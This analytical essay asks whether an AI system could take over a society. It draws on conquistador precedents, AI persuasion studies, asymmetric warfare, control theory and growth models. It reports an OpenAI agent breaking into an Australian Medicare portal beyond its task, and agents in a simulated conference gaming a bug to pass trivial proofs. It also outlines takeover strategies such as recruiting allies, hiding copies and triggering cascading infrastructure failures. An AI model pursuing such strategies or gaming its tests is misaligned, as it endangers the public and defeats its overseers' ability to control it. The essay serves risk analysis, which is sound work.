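OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public address for security tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later, in their daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

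Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, the US date of the break-in. OpenAI took nearly eight of those twelve weeks to find the break-in. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the other four to "validating and investigating the facts".

The agent was looking up an answer and had no plan to attack Australia. The portal held aggregate statistics on an old system, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Officials would surely have reacted faster if hospitals had lost their records. But an AI system gathering access for a later attack would have reason to make each break-in look about as unimportant as this one, so the slow response here may be more relevant than how quickly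 officials would respond to a disaster.

Organisations can learn from such failures. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had learned to inform people even when it had only partial information. By then it was monitoring models in training as they ran, and had told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. That is much faster than twelve weeks, but disclosure still depends on the developer noticing a hack and being willing to report it.

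### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2020 essay for AI Impacts, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, describes three commanders from Spain and Portugal who took over huge territories with tiny forces. He was replying to people who thought that an AI system would need more power than the rest of the world combined before it could take over.

| | Own troops | Opponent | Local allies |
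|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Mexico, 1519–21 | About 500 at the landing, about 1,000 at the final assault | The Aztec empire, with several million people and 80,000–300,000 warriors at the final assault | 80,000–200,000 warriors at the final assault |
| Francisco Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | 168 | The Inca empire, which was larger still | Some Inca generals and their forces |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 | Several rich states and their ports | Local rivals of those states |

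Kokotajlo argues that these men succeeded with a tiny share of the world's resources, little knowledge of the places they attacked, and technology and cunning that were better than their opponents', but not vastly so. They also weren't united. The Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, and Cortés defeated it and added the survivors to his own army.

AI Impacts estimates that Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had. Under the square law, each of his men would have needed to be a million times as effective as an Aztec warrior to match the Aztec force. Their equipment gave them nowhere near that advantage. Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, says that their guns took two minutes to reload and that many of them swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable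 and nearly as good. In 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of the capital and inflicted heavy losses on them.

Kokotajlo argues that conquest is mostly a matter of getting people to obey. A would-be ruler wins a small battle, gains allies, uses them in a larger battle and gains more. People join partly because they expect others to join. A force of 500 that doubled with every victory would pass 100,000 after eight victories, without ever fighting the whole empire at once.

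Disease is the main rival explanation. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the essay, argued that smallpox and other Old World diseases had wrecked Native American societies and that technology and strategy mattered relatively little. He pointed out that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had weapons no better than the Incas'. Africans had immunity to the diseases that killed Native Americans. Kokotajlo responded by limiting his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, then withdrew the limit after reading three long histories of the conquests.

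He was probably right the first time about Peru, where an epidemic and a civil war had weakened the empire before Pizarro reached the emperor. In Mexico the timing supports Barnett less. Smallpox arrived in 1520, months after Cortés took the emperor Moctezuma hostage but before the final siege. It killed Moctezuma's successor, many of the city's defenders and many of Cortés's allies. Neither plague nor civil war explains Afonso's success. But Afonso wanted ports rather than whole empires, and he failed to take Aden, which would have helped him close the Red Sea to his rivals' trade.

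Another objection is that Cortés's army consisted mostly of allies, 98% by Kokotajlo's own estimate. Historians such as Matthew Restall stress that Mexico contained many peoples who were hostile to each other and looked for allies of their own. The people of Tlaxcala, for example, had been fighting the Aztecs for decades and could reasonably think that the Spaniards were helping them. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that the Spaniards' letters and memoirs recast the conquest as a just war. The Spaniards who wrote them also had good reason to exaggerate their own part in it.

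The Aztec Empire, with its millions of people, fell to a large Mexican coalition with very useful help from Spanish specialists, rather than to Cortés's 500 men alone. The two sides were roughly equal in numbers at the final assault. The conquest is therefore a very poor analogy for a tiny force overpowering a united society.

But society isn't united, and the Spaniards ended up ruling their allies as well as their enemies. The main lesson seems to be that a newcomer doesn't need to be stronger than everybody, because it can join one side of an existing quarrel and take control later. It is harder to say why the Tlaxcalans didn't end up in control. The Spaniards could get more men, horses and weapons from overseas, while disease kept killing their allies for decades. The Spaniards also left many local rulers in place at first and took over the Aztecs' system of tribute, so their control grew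 slowly.

An AI system would have no such overseas supply. Until it controlled its own power stations and chip factories, its allies could switch it off once they had beaten their rivals, a power nobody had over Cortés. It might, however, have instances working for several rival factions at once. If those instances coordinated, which is uncertain, they could be better placed than the Spaniards, who only made treaties with several cities and then broke them.

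Peoples without an emperor held out much longer. Pizarro could give orders to the Incas for months by holding their emperor captive, but the Maya had many separate rulers, and their last independent kingdom survived until 1697. The Mapuche of southern Chile, who had no central government, kept their independence until the 1880s. A modern state with one command system could mobilise faster than these peoples could, but an attacker who captured that system would also gain more.

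### Recruiting allies by talking to them

Kokotajlo suggests that a conflict might begin between people with AI advisers and people without them, and that the advisers might end up ruling those they advised. To do that, the advisers would have to be good at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested AI persuasion in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), using experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people.

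In three of their four experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with a human persuader, an AI persuader, or an AI that talked about something non-political. They didn't know whether they were talking to a human or a machine. Persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Participants then rated the policy again.

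The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best could win up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the policies and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The table shows how much further each group moved opinion than the non-political conversations did.

| Persuaders | Change in agreement, in points |
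|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 12.9 |

The coached debaters practiced against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but the coaching didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did.

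In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the non-political conversation, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

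An ally has to do much more than agree with a policy for a few months. The participants were strangers paid to sit through a conversation, and nobody asked them to break the law or betray an employer. A person who refuses such a request may also report it. An AI system's ability to recruit allies would probably depend more on what it could offer them than on how well it argued. The Tlaxcalans, for example, needed little convincing because they already wanted the Aztecs beaten.

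Still, averages may understate the danger. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. A system looking for recruits wouldn't need to convince the average person, because it could talk to millions of people, return every day to those who seemed interested, and concentrate on the few who have a useful password or whose signed orders others follow. No one has yet measured whether repeated conversations build up a lasting effect.

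### Outlasting a stronger side

Weaker sides win wars fairly often. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft studied wars from 1800 to 1998 in which one side was roughly ten times as powerful as the other, judging by population and armed forces. The weaker side won about 29% of them. Its share of wins rose from about 12% in the first half of the nineteenth century to 55% after 1950.

He attributes many of these results to strategy. When both sides fought in the same way, for example with regular armies in open battle, the stronger side won about three-quarters of the time. When the weaker side took the opposite approach, for example by using guerrilla warfare against regular armies, it won about 63% of the time. These figures may overstate how often weaker sides win, because countries with no chance often give in without a fight and so don't appear in lists of wars.

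Andrew Mack proposed another explanation in 1975, with the American war in Vietnam in mind. The weaker side is often fighting for its survival, while the stronger one can lose without much danger. The stronger side's public and politicians therefore lose patience first. The French army in Indochina is thought to have inflicted about three times as many losses as it suffered, but it still withdrew in defeat in 1954.

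In most of these wars, the weaker side won by making a foreign army leave and didn't go on to govern that army's country. North Vietnam, for example, didn't have to occupy Washington to win. These wars therefore offer little evidence that a small AI system could rule a society. They give more reason to think that a system trying only to stay switched on could succeed, since it could hide copies of itself and wait for people to decide that hunting them wasn't worth the effort.

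It also gives people some hope of outlasting a stronger AI system. But Mack's explanation depends on an invader that can go home, and an AI system that ruled people would have no voters to grow tired of the war and perhaps nowhere else to go. Guerrillas have also usually depended on civilians for food and shelter. Stronger sides have often spared those civilians because they wanted to govern them afterwards, but an AI system with no use for human subjects would lack that reason.

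## Does the complexity of a society protect it?

The Maya lasted so long partly because no captured ruler could surrender for all of them. Modern societies may have a similar protection, because nobody understands more than a small part of how one works. An AI system that tried to run a society might therefore keep giving orders that went wrong. But the society may still be easy to wreck, and many governments have ruled people they hardly understood.

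### Three meanings of complexity

Complexity can mean the number of parts a system has and the links between them. The world's 8.2 billion people form about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs, any of which might trade, quarrel or plot together. But having many parts isn't enough to make a system behave in surprising ways, since a bucket of sand has a great many too.

Complexity can also mean the length of the shortest adequate description. Mathematicians use the length of the shortest program that reproduces something, which is the K(μ) in the Legg-Hutter score. The length depends heavily on what counts as adequate. In his 2002 essay *Complexity Rising*, the physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam estimates that it would take about 10³¹ bits to describe all the atoms in one person. A film of the person's whole life would fit on about a million CD-ROMs. The film would contain over a hundred trillion times less information,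 but it would be far more useful to anyone who wants to know the person.

Finally, complexity can mean the number of different things a system can do. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2019), in *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications*, measure it as

$$C = \log_2 N$$

where N is the number of possible behaviours. A light bulb that can only be on or off has a complexity of one bit, and a system with eight behaviours has three bits. The true figure is lower if some behaviours are much more common than others.

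In a contest, this last kind of complexity usually matters most, but only for behaviours large enough to affect the other side. The atoms of a gas can arrange themselves in more ways than the same atoms in a human body, so the gas is more complex at the scale of atoms. At the scale of a room, the human is more complex, because a human can argue, hide or call the police, while the gas has little more than a temperature and a pressure.

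### Bar-Yam's complexity profile

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam define the scale of a behaviour as the number of parts that coordinate to produce it. A complexity profile shows, for each scale, how many bits it takes to describe the system's behaviour at that scale or larger.

| How they decide | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 3 | Scale 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 4 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
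| In two pairs that agree | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| All the same way | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 4 |

The total is the same in each row. As long as the people and their individual options stay fixed, the group can gain large-scale behaviour only by giving up some small-scale variety. Similarly, the workers in a factory can make a few copies of many different products or a huge number of identical cars. The owner can escape this trade-off only by adding workers or machines.

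Bar-Yam claims that modern civilisation behaves in more complex ways than any individual can. An ancient army acted on a large scale, but its movements were simple enough for one general to direct. Nobody directs the food supply of a large city, which involves thousands of shops and restaurants with different needs, and as many different suppliers. A strict hierarchy lets one person's decisions affect many people, but all coordination passes through that person, so the organisation's collective behaviour can't be more complex than they can handle. Bar-Yam thinks this is why so many dictatorships and planned economies gave way in the late twentieth century.

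This account is plausible, but it rests on rough comparisons rather than measurements. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam acknowledge that they haven't precisely calculated a profile for any of their social examples. The history is also more mixed than it looked in 2002. China's Communist Party has kept its monopoly on power while the country has become much richer and more complex, though partly by letting markets set most prices. Bar-Yam also warns that complexity doesn't guarantee a civilisation's survival.

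### Ashby's law

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped to found cybernetics, the study of control, gave a precise reason why a controller needs variety. A disturbance D happens, the controller chooses a response R, and the two together determine the outcome O. Ashby's law of requisite variety is

$$H(O) \ge H(D) - H(R)$$

where H is the amount of variety in bits. If there are n equally likely possibilities, H is log₂ n.

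Suppose a mayor faces eight kinds of emergency and can give only two orders, A and B. The letters in the table are outcomes.

| Emergency | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order A | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
| Order B | b | a | d | c | f | e | h | g |

If the mayor always gives the same order, all eight outcomes can happen. Giving order A in emergencies 1, 3, 5 and 7 and order B in the others leaves only outcomes a, c, e and g. No plan can leave fewer than four, because each outcome appears only once in each row and so can cover at most two of the eight emergencies. The mayor starts with three bits of disturbance, removes one by choosing between two orders, and has two left. To get the same outcome every time, the mayor would need eight different orders.

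The law assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes if the response stays the same. In general terms, this means that H(O|R), the variety of outcomes once the response is known, is at least H(D|R). The proof is then short:

$$H(O) \ge H(O|R) \ge H(D|R) \ge H(D) - H(R)$$

The first step holds because knowing the response can't increase the average uncertainty about the outcome. The second step is the assumption, and the third holds because D and R together have at least as much variety as D alone.

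The assumption often fails in ways that help the controller. A house with thick walls stays at much the same temperature in many kinds of weather, whatever its owner does. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online article on cybernetics, accounts for such buffering by subtracting a further term. Its example is a bacterium that can only move more or less randomly, yet usually finds food and avoids poison in quite a complex environment. A controller can also have more than one acceptable outcome. If the mayor is equally happy with a, c, e and g, two orders are enough.

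However, a controller with enough responses must still choose the right one for each disturbance. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam point out that there are 3,628,800 ways to match ten responses to ten disturbances. Conant and Ashby (1970) proved that, under very broad conditions, a controller that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the thing it controls, with the same structure. This requirement would be very hard to meet for a society, but it applies only to the best and simplest controller, and most rulers have managed with imperfect control.

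Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam extend Ashby's law to require enough variety at every scale where disturbances happen. They use the extended law to explain why guerrillas do well in jungles and mountains, where fighting breaks into many small encounters, and badly in open country, where a big army can use its size. The extension is less secure than the original law. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022) notes that researchers using an earlier formal version of the complexity profile had proved the extended law only for systems whose blocks vary independently, and that it does not hold in general for that version. The paper defines a new class of profiles for which the law holds, but nobody has used one to measure a country.

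A society can also have enough variety in total but divide it badly. In one of Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's examples, two pairs of friends have to move two couches, each of which takes two people to lift. They can move both if each pair takes a couch, but if each couch gets one person from each pair, and strangers can't coordinate, neither couch moves. OpenAI and Services Australia were in a similar position after the Medicare break-in. Each had people who could deal with the problem, but the two organizations seem to have had no direct way to reach each other.

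### The case against a single controller

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument against central control in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He thought that the knowledge an economy runs on, such as which machine is idle, which supplier is reliable and which customer can wait, is never all in one place. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for it. A planner would have to collect all the relevant facts from people who can't put some of them into words, and many of the facts would be out of date before the planner finished.

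Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith go further in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that no mathematical model can capture human minds or societies well enough to predict them, because these systems keep producing new kinds of elements, their behaviour depends on context, and their past is not a representative sample of their future. They conclude that no computer could have the kind of intelligence needed to rule people, since computers can only run mathematical models.

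In the 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that extra intelligence should help less and less as plans reach further into the future, because the world is chaotic and small errors grow. They accept that AI may become far better than people at tasks with quick feedback, but they think people could use AI for this short-term work and so compete with an AI system that makes its own long-term plans.

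A simple model shows why foresight is so expensive in a chaotic system. If errors double in every period of length t, a forecast stays useful for

$$T = t \,\log_2 \frac{E}{e}$$

where e is the error at the start and E is the error that makes the forecast worthless. Suppose errors in somebody's picture of a society double every month. A machine whose initial picture was a thousand times more accurate could see only about ten months further ahead.

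Some evidence suggests that raw intelligence matters less for long-term decisions among humans too. Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer found that the median chief executive of a large Swedish company scored only in about the top 17% of the population on the army's test of cognitive ability. This is weak evidence about machines, because promotion also depends on ambition and social skill. The gap between two people may also be tiny compared with the gap between a person and a very advanced AI system.

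Together these arguments make a strong case that no single mind could run a modern society well. Such a ruler would have to know facts scattered among billions of people, predict how they would react to its orders, and have a suitable response to each reaction.

The need for foresight is the weakest of the three requirements. A driver can't predict where every car will be in an hour, but doesn't need to, because they can keep looking and steering. An AI system that could observe a society every minute and quickly correct its own mistakes would need much less foresight than one that had to commit to a ten-year plan. Some steps are also useful in almost any future. A system that collected money, computers and loyal officials would be in a better position whichever party won the next election.

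### Ruling without understanding

Human rulers have never had a good model of the societies they rule, and one way they compensate is by simplifying those societies. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott describes how governments imposed permanent surnames, standard measures and land registers, which made it much easier to tax and conscript people. In Ashby's terms, a ruler who simplifies a society reduces the variety of the disturbances and so needs fewer responses. A curfew is a very crude example, because soldiers no longer need to work out why each person is on the street.

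Rulers also delegate. Around 1900, about a thousand senior officials of the Indian Civil Service governed nearly 300 million people in British India. They relied on local princes, clerks and police, who knew far more about their own districts than anyone in London. The officials didn't govern particularly well, and millions died in famines, but Britain kept control for almost another half-century.

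Coercion helps a ruler control a society that is too complex to plan. Soviet planners never solved Hayek's problem, and their shops were often short of food, but the Communist Party ruled for about seventy years. Hayek's argument is therefore strong evidence that a planner can't match a market economy, but weak evidence that a planner can't dominate the people in it. An AI ruler could also avoid the planning problem by letting markets run and taxing them.

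Simplifying and coercing a society makes it less productive, because people can't experiment or trade freely. Human rulers usually care about this, as their wealth and armies depend on what their subjects produce. An AI system that ran its own factories and power stations could depend on its subjects much less. Until it had these, its local agents could ignore its orders, steal from it or join the other side, just as a human ruler's agents can.

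### A controller with millions of instances

Hayek had in mind a committee of planners in an office. An AI system could have an instance in every shop and town hall, reporting what it saw within seconds. In 2002 Bar-Yam doubted that a computer program could allocate a country's oil, partly because getting the data in and out would often be impossible. That objection is weaker now that sensors and networks are widespread. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the trends of the last decade continued for another ten years, then for each instance computers can run today, they could run more instances than there are people.

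More instances don't necessarily bring more variety. If they all do the same thing, they have no more distinct behaviours than one instance, as in the last row of the voting table. Instances that all act independently have plenty of variety but can't carry out a plan. To combine variety with planning, a system would need specialised parts that coordinated, so it would face some of the same problems of delegation and communication as a human society. Copies of the same model may also overlook the same possibilities.

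But the trade-off in the table applies only while the number of parts stays fixed, and AI developers keep adding chips. An AI system also needs only enough variety to deal with the people and machines that could stop it, rather than as much as the whole of society has. In the early stages, that might mean dealing with a few hundred engineers and officials. A future system might therefore overcome Bar-Yam's limit on hierarchies, though it would still have trouble with facts that people concealed or choices they hadn't yet made.

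### Predicting, governing, disabling and destroying

These four aims require very different amounts of knowledge.

| Aim | What the system has to know | What it has to be able to do | How much complexity gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a society | How people will react to events and to each other | Collect information | A great deal beyond the near future |
| Govern it | Who could resist, whom to reward, and roughly what people need | Enforce orders almost everywhere for years | Much less if the ruler doesn't care about governing well |
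| Disable it | Which services everything else depends on | Interrupt them faster than people can repair or replace them | Little if there are no substitutes, a lot if there are many |
| Destroy it | What people can't survive | Cause it on a large enough scale | Very little |

An attacker can disrupt a complex society without understanding all of it. For example, someone who wants to cut off a city's electricity needs to know about its substations but not about its politics, schools or restaurants.

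An attack also reverses the roles in Ashby's law. The AI system supplies the disturbances, and society has to keep the outcome within acceptable limits. If there are eight kinds of attack and the defenders have only two responses, at least four different outcomes remain possible, and some of them may be disastrous. Complexity can still protect a society here by giving people many skills and tools with which to respond, rather than by confusing the attacker about how society works.

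Diseases show that destruction takes little knowledge. Bar-Yam points out that microbes behave simply as a group, yet do great harm because huge numbers of them attack the same body in the same way. The bacterium that caused the Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351, without any plan. But even losses on that scale didn't destroy the kingdoms of England and France, which were fighting each other again within a few years. To make sure nobody could resist, an AI system would have to do much more damage, or follow the first disaster with others.

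### When failures spread

Connections between people help them respond to a disaster, but can also spread it. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam imagine 100 ladders, each with a one-in-ten chance of falling. If the ladders stand separately, the chance that they all fall is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Tying them together makes any one ladder much less likely to fall, but creates a real chance that they all fall at once. People may not notice the danger, because the tied ladders will seem safer for years.

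Suppose each failure causes r further failures on average. If r is less than 1, the expected total from one initial failure is

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

If each failure causes r more on average, a single failure leads to an average total of 2 failures when r is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. If r is above 1, a single failure can spread through most of the system. An attacker therefore might not have to break very much. It might be enough to wait for a hot day, when everything is running near its limit, or to switch off the alarms.

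Something like this happened by accident on 14 August 2003. Operators are supposed to run the North American power grid so that it can survive the loss of any one line, and to adjust it after each loss. That afternoon, alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio, and its operators didn't realise. Between 3.05 and 3.41, three major lines sagged into trees and shut down, though the official American and Canadian investigation found that none was carrying more than its rated load. The power moved to other lines, which overloaded and shut down too. Soon after 4.05, the failure spread across eight states and Ontario in about eight minutes, and some 50 million people lost power. Quebec was almost unaffected, because most of its links to its neighbours use direct current, which doesn't pass on that kind of disturbance.

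Most customers had electricity again within two days. The equipment had mostly switched itself off before it could be damaged, so engineers could restart it. An attacker who destroyed large transformers would cause a much longer blackout, since replacements can take a year or more to arrive.

Spare capacity can stop a failure from spreading, even if nobody planned for it. On 1 February 1997 a fire destroyed a factory belonging to Aisin Seiki, which made 99% of a brake valve that Toyota used in its cars. Toyota kept only about four hours' supply and soon had to stop most of its production in Japan. Toshihiro Nishiguchi and Alexandre Beaudet described how some 60 companies began making the valve within days, with help from many more. They included Brother, a sewing machine maker with no experience of car parts. Toyota was close to normal production little more than a week after the fire.

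Toyota had almost no redundancy in valves, but Japan had plenty of machine tools and people who knew how to use them. No central planner could have listed all of those skills in advance, so this is a good example of Hayek's dispersed knowledge protecting a company. But the substitute suppliers all had electricity, telephones and a reason to help Toyota. Redundancy is much less useful if the backups can all fail for the same reason, as ten power stations could if they ran the same faulty software.

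### AI forecasts of political and social events

Landgrebe and Smith's claim that nobody can model a society is partly testable, because researchers now compare AI forecasts with human ones. When the forecasting platform Metaculus launched a new benchmark in February 2026, its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI systems. Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems might overtake its wider community of users by April and the professionals by mid-2027.

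In July the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies human and machine predictions, reported that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that "parity" here means the researchers couldn't find a statistically significant difference between the two groups, not that they had shown the groups to be equal.

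On 5 September 2026 an AI system won one of Metaculus's seasonal forecasting cups for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, while humans came third and fourth. The questions included the price of oil, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat four start-ups that had raised a combined total of more than $15 million.

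The human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world, and Telling the Future compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. Its author works with one of the AI forecasting companies, so this caution goes against his own interest. Hindustan Times also mentions a developer who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on a prediction market. That was one of the best returns in the market's history, and the top performers among many traders will include some who were lucky.

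The AI systems' main advantage seems to be how much they can read. Telling the Future estimates that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take its author a week. One company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question, and followed Vatican newsletters to track the Pope's travels for another. Developers can also test a system repeatedly on the same past event, which doesn't work with human forecasters because they remember the outcome. They give the system only the information available at the time, ask it to predict what happened next, and change its instructions until it improves.

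These results count against the idea that societies are impossible to model at all. Landgrebe and Smith had also doubted that a machine could ever converse as people do. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and with GPT-4.5, which was told to adopt a persona. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. In both cases, the machine learned useful patterns without anyone writing down a complete theory of people.

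But forecasting oil prices well doesn't require modeling everyone who buys oil. Forecasters often start with how frequently similar things have happened and adjust for recent news. A ruler also needs to know what would happen if it acted differently, perhaps in a way nobody has tried. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another, and that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Newer systems have probably improved, but the experts Astral Codex Ten spoke to thought they were still behind the best humans. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a ruler. If a party tends to win elections when the economy is already in trouble, a recession may be more likely after it wins, even if putting it in power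 wouldn't cause one.

It is also unclear how far ahead better forecasters can predict. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in a 2015 study that the best human forecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. This suggests that skilled forecasters can predict much further ahead, but the Metaculus Cup covers only four months, and AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to be tested well over several years.

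Barak and Edelman could therefore still be right about long-term planning. Four months is a short time when governing a country, but most of the attacks described here would take much less. An attacker would benefit more from knowing how officials will react next week than who will win an election in 2032.

The defenders can also buy forecasts. Hindustan Times reports that a prediction from a team of top human forecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Another AI company has already worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. An AI system would have an advantage in forecasting only if it had better models or information than its opponents, or if officials were slower to act on their forecasts.

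## Can an AI system that starts small outgrow everyone else?

An AI system with few resources could still become the larger side if it grew faster than everyone else for long enough. Suppose it starts with a share s of some resource. It grows at the rate g_AI and the rest of the world at the rate g_rest. These are continuous rates, meaning the natural logarithm of the factor by which each side grows in a year. The system starts with s/(1 − s) times as much as the rest, and this ratio grows at the rate g_AI − g_rest. The number of years until the two sides are level is therefore

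$$t = \frac{\ln\left(\frac{1-s}{s}\right)}{g_{\text{AI}} - g_{\text{rest}}}$$

The table gives the time to parity if the rest of the world grows by 3% a year, roughly the growth rate of the world economy.

| Starting share | AI system grows 10% a year | AI system doubles every year | AI system grows tenfold every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 years | 6.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 0.1% | 105 years | 10.4 years | 3.0 years |
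| 0.0001% | 210 years | 20.8 years | 6.1 years |

The time a system needs to outgrow everyone else depends much less on its starting share than on the gap between the growth rates. A system that starts with a millionth of the total instead of a thousandth needs only twice as long.

The formula assumes that both rates stay constant, but few things double every year for a decade. Suppose the system that starts with 0.1% doubles every year for five years and then slows to 10% a year. It has less than 3% of the total when it slows down, and needs another 55 years to catch up.

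The formula also treats the two sides as separate economies. In practice, an AI system would have to buy chips and electricity from the rest of the world and sell its work there, so its suppliers and customers would grow faster too. If they copied its methods and grew by 60% a year while it doubled every year, it would take 31 years to catch up instead of 10.

The strongest assumption is that the rest of the world doesn't respond. A society that noticed a system doubling every year could tax it, refuse to sell it chips or cut off its electricity. This would be easiest in the early years, when the system was still small.

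### Tenfold growth in effective computing

Growth of tenfold a year may sound absurd, but Genewein and colleagues estimate that *effective computing* is growing about that fast. Effective computing is the amount of computing available for AI, adjusted for improvements in software. If a new algorithm does the same job with a third of the arithmetic, a company's effective computing triples although it has bought no new chips. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly factors:

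$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

Each year, chips do about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on them, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Multiplying these factors gives roughly elevenfold annual growth, which is rounded down to ten because each factor is uncertain. Another estimate puts the algorithm factor at six, which would give more than twentyfold growth.

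This tenfold growth is an estimate for AI as a whole, so putting it into the formula doesn't show that a single AI system will overtake humanity in three years. Developers that all grow tenfold stay the same size relative to each other. The threefold gain from algorithms also adds no chips, money or factories. A data centre running better software may do far more work, but it uses the same power supply and its owner can still switch it off.

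Spending can't keep growing by a factor of 2.5 each year for much longer either, unless the whole economy grows faster. Companies already invest almost $1 trillion a year in AI. Five more years of that growth would bring annual investment to about $98 trillion, nearly as much as the world now produces in a year.

Genewein and colleagues list seven things that could slow AI progress, and something that might counter each one.

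| Possible obstacle | Why progress might slow | What might prevent this |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good human text, perhaps this decade | AI systems produce useful data through simulation and practice |
| Money and natural resources | Investment, energy and chip production can't keep up | AI earns more money and uses resources more efficiently |
| Neural networks | The current approach can't reach human-level AI | Researchers extend or replace it |
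| Harder research | Researchers have already made the easy discoveries | AI systems do more of the research |
| Abstraction | Systems trained on human ideas can't form new concepts | Many systems work together, or learn from the physical world |
| Evaluation | Nobody can grade superhuman work quickly and reliably | AI systems help with the grading |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to regulation | Companies and states fear falling behind |

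Research can become harder over time. By one estimate, keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If the number of AI researchers a developer could run grew tenfold a year, it would be 18 times as large after about fifteen months. But these researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish and for new chip factories to be built.

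The evaluation problem has already appeared on a small scale. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference where AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied it, although some objected and staged a boycott. A system trying to improve itself could similarly get very good at passing its own tests without becoming more capable.

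### Yudkowsky and Hanson

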